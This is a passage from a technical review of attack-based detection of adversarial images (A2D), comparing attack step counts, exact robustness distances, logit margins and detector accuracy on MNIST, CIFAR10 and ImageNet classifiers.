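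This version of JSMA can only brighten pixels, so it can miss an easy label change. In the linear example, the second pixel is the only one that lowers the score when brightened, and raising it from 0.50 to 1 lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.32. JSMA then fails because it has no other useful pixel to brighten, although darkening the first pixel alone would have changed the label.

The boundary attack works in the opposite direction from BIM. It starts from an image that already has a different label and moves it closer to x while keeping that label. Because the starting image already counts as a success, Zhao and colleagues (2021) stopped the attack once the mean squared difference from x fell below 0.02, which is an L2 distance of about 4 on an MNIST image. The step count therefore measures how quickly the attack gets within that distance of x. The attack needs no gradients or logits, so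 a defender can run it without access to the model's internals.

To check the choice, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the average time or number of steps an attack needed differed between normal and adversarial images. For an L2 version of FGSM, the p-value for time was 0.82, so there was no sign of a difference. For the four attacks they kept, the p-values for step counts ranged from about 10⁻⁷ for JSMA to 10⁻³⁵ for BIM. The average step counts therefore differ, but with a thousand or more images per group, averages can differ clearly even when the groups overlap heavily. AUROC is a better test of whether step counts separate individual inputs.

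### Steps, seconds and distance

Zhao and colleagues used running time to select the attacks but the number of steps to build the detector. Running time depends on the processor and on whatever else the computer is doing, so it can vary between runs on the same image. A deterministic attack takes the same number of steps on any machine, apart from small rounding differences. When Zhao and colleagues ran JSMA on 100 MNIST and 100 CIFAR10 images, running time and the number of steps rose together, so dropping time loses little information.

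Step counts are comparable only between inputs attacked with the same method and settings. One step of JSMA takes a single pixel to full brightness, while one step of BIM can shift every pixel slightly. Steps also differ in how much computation they take. FAB uses two forward passes and one backward pass per step, while PGD uses one of each.

Measuring robustness by distance instead of step count would avoid the problem of units and would not round every result up to a whole step. But an attack that minimises distance must keep running after its first success to search for a closer adversarial example, whereas BIM with early stopping can finish after one step on an input next to the decision boundary. Early stopping therefore suits the detection of adversarial examples, which should need the fewest steps.

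### When the attack fails

If an attack never changes the label, there is no upper bound and the cost is unknown. In the table above, BIM with a limit of 0.1 reaches that limit after ten steps, when the score is still 0.42. Further steps are clipped back to the limit, so running it longer would not help. A maximum number of steps can also stop an attack before the label changes, which is why Zhao and colleagues raised BIM's maximum from 10 to 500 in the 2021 experiments.

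For these inputs, Zhao and colleagues suggested stopping the attack at a maximum number of steps and treating the input as normal, which they said would save computation without affecting the true-positive or false-positive rate. This is correct as long as the maximum is no lower than the detector's cut-off. For example, in one test of BIM on MNIST the cut-off was 122 steps, so a detector with a maximum of 200 would make the same decisions as one with no maximum. A maximum would work badly for detecting backdoored inputs, though, because it would hide their unusually high step counts.

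A high step count can mean that the input is robust or that the attack is too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test to tell the two cases apart. For each image, the test samples some points well within the allowed radius and others on its edge. It then replaces the network's last layer with a new one, trained to give the two groups different labels. The points on the edge are now adversarial examples by construction, so a good attack should find one. The attacks used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. A defender could run the same test on a detection attack before trusting its high step counts.

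### Gradients that mislead the attack

BIM depends on the gradient, so gradient masking can make a fragile input look robust. The two-unit network from the last section is an extreme case, because its gradient at x = 0.5 is zero and BIM never moves the input. The input gets the maximum cost, although the boundary is only 0.2 away.

Very large logits can have the same effect. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

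∇J = (p_y − 1)·∇Z_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ·∇Zᵢ.

When p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and so is every coefficient in this formula. Taking the sign makes up for a small gradient, but not for one that the computer rounds to exactly zero. In the linear example, multiplying the weights and the constant by 1,000 raises the score to 820. The other label's probability is then about e⁻⁸²⁰, which a computer stores as zero. BIM therefore doesn't move the input, though the distance is still 0.205.

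Croce and Hein found a real case in a 110-layer CIFAR10 network proposed as a defence. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, PGD gave a robust accuracy of 90.2%. Dividing all the logits by a million does not change any label, but it lowered the figure to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB gave 0.3% on the original network without adjustment. It divides a difference between logits by the gradient of that same difference, so the scale cancels out. This does not work in a completely flat region, where FAB would have to divide by zero.

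The fixed step size is another weakness. A second paper by Croce and Hein, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), showed that PGD's loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a misleading guide to an attack's strength. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and halves the step size when progress stalls. It is a stronger attack, but its steps would be a poor measure of distance. With ε = 0.3, the first step would move both inputs in the linear example to the limit and across the boundary, so each would need only 1 step.

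### The objection that step counts depend on the path

Researchers have also used step counts in adversarial training, and the dispute there bears directly on whether they are a good measurement. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argued that a network does not have enough capacity to fit every attacked training image, so it should concentrate on those closest to the boundary. They estimate closeness by κ, the smallest number of PGD steps that changes the label, and take κα as the approximate distance. If PGD may take at most K steps, an image gets the weight

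(1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2,

where λ is a constant that makes the weights more or less equal. The method then rescales the weights within each batch. With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image that takes 3 steps gets a weight of 0.98 before rescaling, one that takes 7 gets 0.02, and one that reaches the maximum gets almost nothing.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, objected that these counts are discrete and path-dependent. In one example, PGD stopped making progress on an image by about step 14 and still had not succeeded at step 50, so the image scored 50 and looked very robust. With momentum and a better choice of step size, the attack followed a similar path at first but changed the label at step 15. They also found that CIFAR10 images with the usual maximum score of 10 steps included both robust and vulnerable ones.

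They proposed replacing the count with the probabilistic margin, the model's probability for the correct label minus its highest probability for any other label:

PM(x, y) = p_y(x) − maxⱼ≠y pⱼ(x).

If the model gives the correct label 0.6 and the runner-up 0.4, the margin is 0.2. It is zero on the boundary and negative for a misclassified input. Wang and colleagues calculate it on either the original image or the attacked one. The margin is continuous, and calculating it on the original image requires no attack. On the attacked image, it still depends on the point PGD reached, so the objection still partly applies to that version.

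The comparison of the two measures used CIFAR10 networks trained with different weights. The networks were tested with 100-step PGD and with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks that includes Auto-PGD and FAB. The margins in this comparison come from the attacked images.

| Weighting of training images | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48.9% | 44.9% |
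| By step count | 54.8% | 33.4% |
| By probabilistic margin | 55.3% | 44.2% |

Weighting by step count raised accuracy against PGD, the attack that produced the counts, but lowered it severely against AutoAttack. This fits the objection, because an image that PGD wrongly scores as robust gets almost no weight in training. The case for weighting by margin is weaker, since under AutoAttack it did no better than equal weights here, although it raised accuracy from 48.1% to 50.6% with another training method, TRADES.

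Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) also used margins in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*. They ran PGD on only a quarter of each training batch, favouring images with a small difference between the correct label's logit and the next highest. On CIFAR10, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 40.3%, compared with 30.2% when they picked the quarter at random and 38.0% when they attacked every image. So the margin helps to find the images that matter for adversarial training, at least when comparing images within a single model.

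But a margin measures the model's confidence rather than a distance in the input space, so it has the same flaw as the largest logit. Doubling the weights and the constant in the linear example raises the probabilistic margin from 0.39 to 0.68, but BIM with a step size of 0.01 still takes 21 steps.

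## How closely attack cost follows true robustness

Checking an attack's estimate requires knowing the true minimal perturbation, so the best tests use networks small enough for an exact solver. On those networks, the distances that attacks find are close to the true minimum. There is much less evidence that step counts, which A2D uses, follow true robustness.

### Attack distances against exact distances

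Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on each image, kept the closest adversarial example, and compared its L-infinity distance with the exact distance computed by MIPVerify. They excluded images on which the solver crashed, which left 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR10 images. For each dataset, they trained three small architectures in three ways each: normally, with adversarial training, and with adversarial training that also prunes the network.

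The attack distances were on average 4.1% longer than the true distances on MNIST and 2.2% longer on CIFAR10. For 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR10 images, the error was less than 1/255, the smallest pixel change an 8-bit image can store. Marro and Lombardi also fitted a straight line relating the two distances. Its R², the share of the variation in one distance that the line explains, averaged 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR10.

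The error ranged from 0.3% to 8.8% across networks. In all six architectures, it was larger after adversarial training than after normal training, rising in the worst case from 4.5% to 8.8%. Attack distances may therefore be less accurate on models that resist attacks, although R² was still 0.981 for the worst network.

These figures exclude images for which the solver could not prove that it had found the smallest distance, which made up 44% of the images for one CIFAR10 network. If images that are hard for the solver are also hard for attacks, the averages make the attacks look more accurate than they are. The results show little sign of this. On the one CIFAR10 architecture where the solver finished every image, the attack distances were 2.1% to 3.1% too long, compared with 1.4% to 3.2% on the architecture with the most exclusions.

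Marro and Lombardi released the adversarial examples from both the solver and the attacks as a dataset, UG100. Anyone with a new attack can run it on the same images and see how much larger its perturbations are than the true minimum.

### Why a predictable overestimate is harmless

An attack that always overestimated robustness by 10% would still rank inputs correctly, and a detector could compensate by adjusting its cut-off. To flag every input with true robustness below 0.12, it would flag estimates below 0.132. The same holds whenever the estimate rises linearly with true robustness, so R² matters more here than the average error.

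Even with an R² of 0.992, the typical error after correction is √(1 − 0.992), or about 9%, of the standard deviation of the distances. If that standard deviation were 0.02, the error would be about 0.002, and the attacks could easily rank two images in the wrong order if their distances differed by less than that.

Single attacks did much worse than the full set. These are the results with the slower of Marro and Lombardi's two main groups of settings:

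| Attack | MNIST: average overestimate | MNIST: R² | CIFAR10: average overestimate | CIFAR10: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.9% | 0.966 | 20.0% | 0.934 |
| PGD | 11.0% | 0.975 | 19.4% | 0.952 |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 0.923 | 6.1% | 0.989 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 0.910 | 10.7% | 0.926 |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 0.761 | 31.8% | 0.847 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 0.812 | 509% | 0.174 |
| Random noise | 414% | 0.623 | 1,207% | 0.910 |
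| All seven | 4.1% | 0.992 | 2.2% | 0.997 |

One attack can be more accurate than another and still follow the true distances less closely. On CIFAR10, the distances found by random noise were about 13 times too long on average, but they followed the true distances almost as closely as the Carlini–Wagner attack's did. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which moves along the decision boundary towards the input, had less than half the average error of random noise, but its distances followed the true ones far less closely.

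A few well-chosen attacks gave most of the benefit of the full set. BIM, Brendel–Bethge and Carlini–Wagner together had an R² of 0.988 on MNIST and 0.935 on CIFAR10. With faster settings, they reached 0.986 and 0.993. The faster settings made almost no difference to the full set's results. Its distances were then 4.7% too long on MNIST and 2.0% too long on CIFAR10, with R² values of 0.990 and 0.998. Marro and Lombardi also tried budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 calls to the model and found that DeepFool gave adequate results with very few calls.

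Because the error is predictable, an attack's upper bound can also be turned into an approximate lower bound. Marro and Lombardi fitted a line that only 1% of true distances should fall below, then tested it on other images. In 35 of 36 combinations of network and settings, between 0.9% and 1.3% of true distances fell below the line, and in the remaining one, 4.1% did. Fitting the line requires exact distances, which a defender with a large network does not have, but ranking inputs does not require this correction.

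### Errors that depend on the image

An earlier test shows how a single attack can get the ranking wrong. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) checked the Carlini–Wagner attack against the verifier Reluplex. They attacked each of ten MNIST images towards all nine other labels, giving 90 cases per network and norm. Their network had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. For each case, they started from the attack's distance and used repeated Reluplex queries to find the true minimum to within 0.001.

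Under the L-infinity norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on the normally trained network and 81 on an adversarially trained version. In both sets, the true distance was on average 11.6% shorter than the attack's, but in many cases it was 30% or 40% shorter.

When the attack made one of these large errors on an image for one target label, it often did badly on that image for other labels too. On the adversarially trained network, the true distances for an image of a 9 were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's. The untargeted distance is the smallest over all target labels, so it does not remove an error that affects most of them. Compared with other images, an image like this will look more robust than it is.

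This happened because gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and settled on a more distant one. A small initial step in the right direction fixed the problem, but random steps did not help much. Adding random restarts to the same attack may therefore help less than adding a different attack, which fits Marro and Lombardi's results for the combined attacks.

Averages over many cases were more reliable. For the 35 L-infinity cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the true average distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. An attack can therefore compare two models well even if it misjudges some individual inputs.

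### Larger networks and other kinds of input

Marro and Lombardi tested only small networks, and they warn that their results may not hold for other datasets or other defended models. All their images came from ordinary test sets, so they did not measure the error on adversarial, backdoored or mislabelled inputs. The lack of data on backdoored models is a particular gap, because these models have been deliberately trained to respond differently to the trigger.

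For larger models there are no exact distances to compare with, so researchers use the best distance that any attack has found. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR10 and ImageNet models. They gave every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes. For each image, the shortest distance from any attack served as the reference. An attack's score on one model is

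(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A\*),

where ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the smallest radius at which the reference distances bring robust accuracy down to zero. A is the area under the graph of robust accuracy against radius, from 0 to ε₀, using the attack's distances. A\* is the same area using the reference distances. A score of 1 means that the attack matched the reference on every image.

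For example, suppose a model classifies two images correctly, with reference distances of 0.1 and 0.3, and an attack finds 0.2 and 0.4. Then ε₀ is 0.3, A is 0.25 and A\* is 0.20, so the attack scores 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. But the attack overestimates both distances by exactly 0.1, so it still ranks the images correctly. An attack may therefore be a useful measuring tool despite a low score, and its errors may be unpredictable even when its score is fairly high.

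Cinà and colleagues found that very few attacks outperformed the rest. They also found five programming errors, and that different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results. Some implementations return the last adversarial example they reach instead of the one closest to the original input. A defender's cut-off set with one software library may therefore not work with another.

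The reference distances are only upper bounds, and a new attack can lower them. In 2018, researchers considered the Carlini–Wagner attack the best at finding close adversarial examples. The attack in Croce and Hein's *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) then beat it in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%.

### Step counts and running time

These comparisons all used distance as the measure of attack cost. Even for BIM, Marro and Lombardi searched for the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded and recorded the distance to the closest adversarial example. A2D counts steps instead, which adds rounding and path dependence as further sources of error.

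The most direct evidence for A2D's measure comes from Zhao and colleagues (2021), who plotted JSMA's attack time against the CLEVER score for 100 MNIST and 100 CIFAR10 images. They concluded that less robust inputs are quicker to attack. But they gave no correlation coefficient, and CLEVER only estimates robustness. JSMA also works under the L0 norm, which CLEVER does not cover.

The plots are also limited because they include only images with CLEVER scores between 0 and 0.3. Normal MNIST images in the same work averaged about 3.6, so the MNIST plot covers fragile inputs and leaves out typical normal ones. The CIFAR10 plot is more representative, since normal CIFAR10 images averaged about 0.39.

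Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, studied step counts directly, but to compare models rather than inputs. Durgule trained three versions of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. One was trained normally and two adversarially, with L-infinity limits of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule then ran 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per model and recorded the loss, the gradient direction and the step at which the model first misclassified the image.

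| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The average loss rose similarly for the two adversarially trained models, and their final values differed by only 0.052. Durgule argues that step counts separated all three models more clearly. Most images failed at the first step on the normal model. Failures were spread over many steps on the model trained at 0.1, and many images survived all 20 steps on the model trained at 0.2.

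The contrast between the normal model and the other two is convincing, but the contrast between the two adversarially trained models is weaker than it looks. Durgule recorded these attacks at a limit of 0.1, where the two models have nearly the same robust accuracy, so similar loss curves are expected. The large gap in robust accuracy appears only at 0.2. The accuracies also imply that, at 0.1, about 85% of correctly classified images on one model and 89% on the other keep their label even under the worst of three random starts. Any difference in when the label changes must therefore come from a small minority of images.

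Durgule's step counts are also a poor guide to distance. PGD began at a random point up to 0.1 from the original image in each pixel, the length of four steps. An image that failed at the first step could therefore have been at any distance from the boundary up to about 0.1. A2D avoids this problem when it starts BIM from the input itself.

None of these studies compares step counts with exact distances for individual inputs. UG100 already includes the exact distances, so such a test would be fairly easy. BIM's distances alone had an R² of 0.966 with the exact distances on MNIST and 0.934 on CIFAR10. Its step counts would probably match them less closely because of the rounding and the path.

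### The logit margin as a cheaper measure

The logit margin is the model's highest logit minus its second highest. Computing it takes one run of the model and no attack. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a version based on the correct label as a common measure for single inputs.

The scale of the logits makes margins misleading when comparing models, but it does not affect the ranking of inputs to the same model, since doubling every margin leaves their order unchanged. Margins may still misrank these inputs if the logits change faster around some than others. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) includes a theorem that relates an input's robustness to its margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant, the same ratio that CLEVER estimates.

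Suppose one input has a margin of 2, which falls by 20 per unit of distance toward the boundary. Another has a margin of 1, which falls by 5 per unit. The first input is 0.1 from the boundary and the second is 0.2 from it, so the input with the larger margin is less robust.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, define the condition under which this never happens. Write m(x) for the logit margin of x. A model is margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs,

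d\*(x₁) ≤ d\*(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂).

They prove that this is both sufficient and necessary for the margin to separate robust from non-robust inputs perfectly at every radius:

- **Sufficient.** Choose a radius ε and call every input with d\*(x) ≤ ε non-robust. Among a finite set of inputs, take the non-robust one with the largest distance and use its margin as the cut-off. Since the two orders agree, every non-robust input has a margin at or below the cut-off, and every robust input has a larger one.
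- **Necessary.** If the model is not margin-consistent, some pair is in the wrong order, like the two inputs above. Set ε to 0.1. The first input is now non-robust and the second is robust. But any cut-off high enough to flag the first, with its margin of 2, also flags the second, with its margin of 1.

The theorem does not show that any real model has this property. Ngnawé and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how close models come to having it. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

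### Where the logit margin works and where it fails

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 CIFAR10 models and 13 CIFAR100 models, all trained to resist attacks. For each model, they used the FAB attack to estimate the distances of 10,000 test images, so their "true" distances are also upper bounds. As a check, they calculated robust accuracy at 8/255 from the FAB distances and compared it with AutoAttack's. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 0.48 on CIFAR100.

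They then used the margin to detect images that FAB could flip within 8/255. The last column gives the share of robust images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the non-robust ones.

| Models | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of the 19 on CIFAR10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
| All 13 on CIFAR100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |
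| CIFAR10 model from Xu and colleagues (2023) | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| CIFAR10 model from Ding and colleagues (2020) | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |

On ImageNet, τ ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 across five models, each tested on 1,000 images. The margin is therefore a good way to rank inputs for most of these models, but the false-positive rates are high for a detector that has to run on every input.

The two failures are hard to predict from a model's overall robustness. The model from Xu and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, higher than most of the others. Both models were trained with methods designed to increase the distance between training images and the boundary, which may have weakened the link between distance and margin. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an L2 model from Ding and colleagues, also trained with such a method, had a τ of 0.66.

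Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the logit margin works when the network's inner layers roughly preserve distances, at least in directions that lead to the boundary. For the two models where it failed, they trained a small extra network to predict the FAB distance from the output of the layer before the logits. Using 5,000 training images, 1,000 of them held back for validation, this raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one model and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. The inner layers therefore contained information about distance that the logit margin had lost.

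A defender could find out whether the margin works for their own model by attacking a sample of inputs. For most of their models, Ngnawé and colleagues needed to attack only 500 images to choose a margin cut-off that gave a good estimate of robust accuracy on all 10,000. After that, checking each new input takes only one run of the model, which is far less compute than A2D needs.

But the results from Ngnawé and colleagues cover only robustly trained models, whereas A2D is also meant for ordinary ones. On an ordinary model, almost every image may be within 8/255 of the boundary, so a detector for non-robust inputs would flag nearly everything. Ngnawé and colleagues also note that finding non-robust inputs differs from finding adversarial examples, because a normal image can lie close to the boundary too. The adversarial examples that FAB produced had very small margins, but FAB is designed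 to stop right at the boundary. The researchers did not study inputs crafted to make the margin misleading, which they left for future work.

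## Telling adversarial examples from normal inputs

A2D can detect adversarial examples only if they lie closer to the decision boundary than normal inputs do. Attacks that minimise distance produce such examples almost by definition, but attacks that take one large step can land well past the boundary.

### Why adversarial examples end up near the boundary

Let δ\* be the smallest change that alters the label of x, which is what a distance-minimising attack looks for. Any shorter change leaves the label as it was, so x + δ\* must lie on the very edge of its new region. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, write this as

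f(x + (1 − μ)δ\*) = f(x) for some μ just above 0.

The attacker had to move the input by the full length of δ\*, but a defender can change the label back by moving it a tiny fraction μ of that distance.

In the three-pixel linear example, the image starts 0.205 from the boundary. BIM with steps of 0.01 crosses the boundary on its 21st step and stops 0.005 past it, so a defender who runs BIM on the result needs one step to cross back.

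FGSM's single step can move an image further than it needs to go to cross the boundary. With ε = 0.3, it moves the same image 0.095 past the boundary, and BIM then takes 10 steps to bring it back. With ε = 0.42, it moves the image 0.215 past, and BIM takes 22 steps, one more than for the original image. An attacker willing to make large changes can therefore produce an adversarial example that looks as robust as a normal input.

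Morimoto and colleagues measured both distances on real networks. They made 1,000 adversarial examples with each of seven attacks, then attacked each example again until its label changed. These are average L2 distances with BIM as the second attack:

| First attack | MNIST: first | MNIST: second | CIFAR10: first | CIFAR10: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 2.49 | 0.016 | 0.27 | 0.0008 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.40 | 0.0006 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |
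| DeepFool | 1.80 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| FGSM | 4.34 | 0.005 | 1.14 | 0.005 |
| Local search | 7.15 | 0.14 | 5.76 | 0.03 |

When BIM was both the first and the second attack, the second distance was about 160 times shorter than the first on MNIST and more than 300 times shorter on CIFAR10. The smallest difference was about tenfold, for DeepFool on MNIST. FGSM's examples were also very close to the boundary, which suggests that its steps here were barely large enough to change the label.

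The second attack restored the original label for at least 91% of examples in every combination of dataset and attacks, except when a targeted attack overshot, so the nearest region is normally the one the image came from. When FGSM targeted the model's fifth most likely label, the second attack restored the original label for only 12% to 17% of examples.

### CLEVER scores of adversarial examples

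Zhao and colleagues tested the same idea with CLEVER scores. They used 100 images per dataset in both 2021 and 2024. These are the average untargeted scores:

| Images | MNIST, 2021 | CIFAR10, 2021 | MNIST, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.56 | 0.39 | 0.0069 |
| FGSM | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.0031 |
| BIM | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.0022 |
| JSMA | 0.055 | 0.013 | 0.0003 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

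Adversarial examples scored lower than normal images in every case, so the table is good evidence for the direction of the effect. It is poor evidence for the size, which varied greatly between the two experiments. The average score for normal MNIST images was about 500 times smaller in 2024 than in 2021, and the ratio between normal images and FGSM examples fell from about 33 to 2.2. The experiments used different trained models and different attack software, but it isn't obvious why either would shift the scores so far.

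For FGSM on CIFAR10, even the direction of the difference between normal images and FGSM examples is uncertain. The 90% confidence intervals run from 0.20 to 0.57 for normal images and from 0.11 to 0.44 for FGSM examples, so they overlap for most of their length.

Zhao and colleagues also computed targeted scores. In the 2021 MNIST test, normal images scored 139 times higher than BIM examples on the untargeted measure, but only 24 times higher when the target was the fifth most likely label. They explain that an untargeted attack on an adversarial example usually returns it to its original label, which is just across the boundary. A2D therefore uses untargeted attacks where it can and otherwise targets the second most likely label.

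### The two A2D detectors

A2D compares an incoming input's step counts with those of known inputs. Zhao and colleagues built two versions of this comparison.

The nearest-neighbour detector needs examples of both kinds:

1. Run the detection attack on a set of normal inputs and a set of adversarial examples, and store the step counts.
2. Run it on the new input.
3. Find the K stored counts closest to the new one.
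4. Flag the input if more of these K counts come from adversarial examples than from normal inputs.

Suppose the stored counts are 1, 3, 8 and 40 for adversarial examples and 25, 60, 110 and 150 for normal inputs, and K is 3. If a new input takes 10 steps, its nearest neighbours are 8, 3 and 1, all adversarial, so the detector flags it. If an input takes 45 steps, its nearest neighbours are 40, 60 and 25, two of them normal, so it passes. The experiments used K = 100. To combine several detection attacks, the detector stores a list for each input, with one count per attack, and looks for the nearest lists.

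The Z-score detector needs only normal inputs. It calculates the mean m and standard deviation s of their step counts, and gives a new input with count α the score

z = (α − m) / s.

The detector flags an input if its z-score, z, is below a cut-off h. With a mean of 150 steps and a standard deviation of 50, an input that takes 60 steps scores −1.8. The experiments used h = −1.28, the value that 10% of a normal distribution falls below. In this example, the detector would flag anything under about 86 steps. If the counts do not follow a normal distribution, the detector first applies a Box–Cox transformation, which raises them to a power chosen to make their distribution more symmetrical.

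To combine several attacks, the defender builds a Z-score detector for each and flags an input if at least k of them flag it. Zhao and colleagues tried every value of k with four detectors on MNIST:

| Detectors that must flag the input | Adversarial examples caught | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 25.2% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 0% |

They used k = 2 in the main experiments. The 2021 version instead defines k as the number of detectors that must classify an input as normal for it to pass. With four detectors, k = 2 then means that three must flag an input to reject it, so the same setting gives a stricter rule for rejection.

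The choice between the two designs depends on what the defender knows about the attacker. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) notes that detectors trained on adversarial examples often fail on types of attack that were not in their training data. The Z-score detector avoids this problem because it is built without adversarial examples. In the experiments below, the nearest-neighbour detector stored examples from the same attacks it was tested on, an advantage it might not have in practice.

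### How well step counts separate the two groups

Zhao and colleagues tested A2D in three software environments, each taken from earlier work on detection and each with its own models and attacks. The normal images were ones the model classified correctly. The table gives the AUROC of the step count of L-infinity BIM for each attack used to make the adversarial examples. In the third column, that attack is BIM in the first environment and DeepFool in the others.

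| Environment and model | FGSM | BIM or DeepFool | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: MNIST, 99.1% accurate | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| 1: CIFAR10, 80.3% accurate | 0.712 | 0.864 | 0.955 | 0.998 |
| 2: MNIST, 98.3% accurate | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| 2: CIFAR10, 90.5% accurate | 0.899 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.918 |
| 3: MNIST, 98.4% accurate | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
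| 3: CIFAR10, 96.2% accurate | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| 3: ImageNet, 77.4% accurate | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.973 |

One more attack on MNIST brings the total to 29 tests. The AUROC was above 0.95 in 25 of them, and BIM's step count did better than the other detectors from the same environment in 24. Many of the margins in the third environment were too small to matter, since both methods scored above 0.99.

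The four weaker results are all on CIFAR10. The worst is 0.712, for FGSM examples on the least accurate CIFAR10 model. A competing method scored 0.789 there using local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many independent directions the data vary in around an input.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model with 80% accuracy leaves many normal images close to the boundary, so their step counts look like those of adversarial examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because step counts separated Carlini–Wagner examples from normal images almost perfectly on the same model. FGSM's fixed step of 0.05 probably matters too, since it would carry many images well past the boundary, making them harder to tell from normal images.

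The third environment used a different version of FGSM, with an L2 step of 0.016, so its much better CIFAR10 result may come from the smaller attack as well as the better model. Rojas writes that detectors are usually more effective against larger attacks. A2D is more effective against smaller ones, because small perturbations leave an input closest to the boundary.

### The combined detectors

A detector has to decide from the step counts whether an input is adversarial. Zhao and colleagues combined all four detection attacks and measured accuracy on the models from the second environment and the ImageNet model from the third.

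| Dataset | Nearest neighbours: accuracy | False positives | Z-score: accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.35% | 1.9% | 98.02% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR10 | 92.66% | 7.6% | 87.32% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet | 94.48% | 10.8% | 96.24% | 11.8% |

On CIFAR10, the nearest-neighbour version detected 98.7% of JSMA examples and 99.4% of DeepFool examples, but only 89.9% of Carlini–Wagner examples and 82.9% of FGSM examples. The Z-score version detected 78.9% of Carlini–Wagner examples and 70.8% of FGSM examples.

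The accuracy figures understate the importance of false positives. Each figure is an unweighted average over groups of test images, and normal images are only one of the five groups (six on MNIST). On CIFAR10, for example, the four detection rates and the 92.4% of normal images that passed average to 92.66%. With five groups, a detector that flagged every input would score 80%. In ordinary use, where nearly every input is normal, the ImageNet detector's accuracy would be close to 89% instead of 94.48%.

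Combining attacks does not always help. On ImageNet, the L2 version of BIM alone scored 95.08% using nearest neighbours, slightly more than all four attacks together. The benefit of combining them was clearest on CIFAR10, where the best single attack scored 87.90%.

The choice of classifier for the step counts also matters more than Zhao and colleagues suggest. They write that other classifiers reach similar accuracy, but their results for MNIST vary widely. Nearest neighbours correctly identified 99.6% of adversarial examples and 98.1% of normal images, compared with 90.2% and 94.6% for a random forest and 77.9% and 64.2% for a support vector machine. The alternatives ran with default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap.

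### What detection costs

A detection attack queries the model at every step, and normal inputs take the most steps. These are the average numbers of queries for adversarial examples and normal images:

| Detection attack | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, L-infinity | 16 and 148 | 14 and 65 | 1 and 4 |
| BIM, L2 | 38 and 352 | 29 and 129 | 1 and 7 |
| JSMA | 20 and 240 | 6 and 33 | 6 and 67 |
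| Boundary attack | 92 and 319 | 252 and 744 | 143 and 451 |

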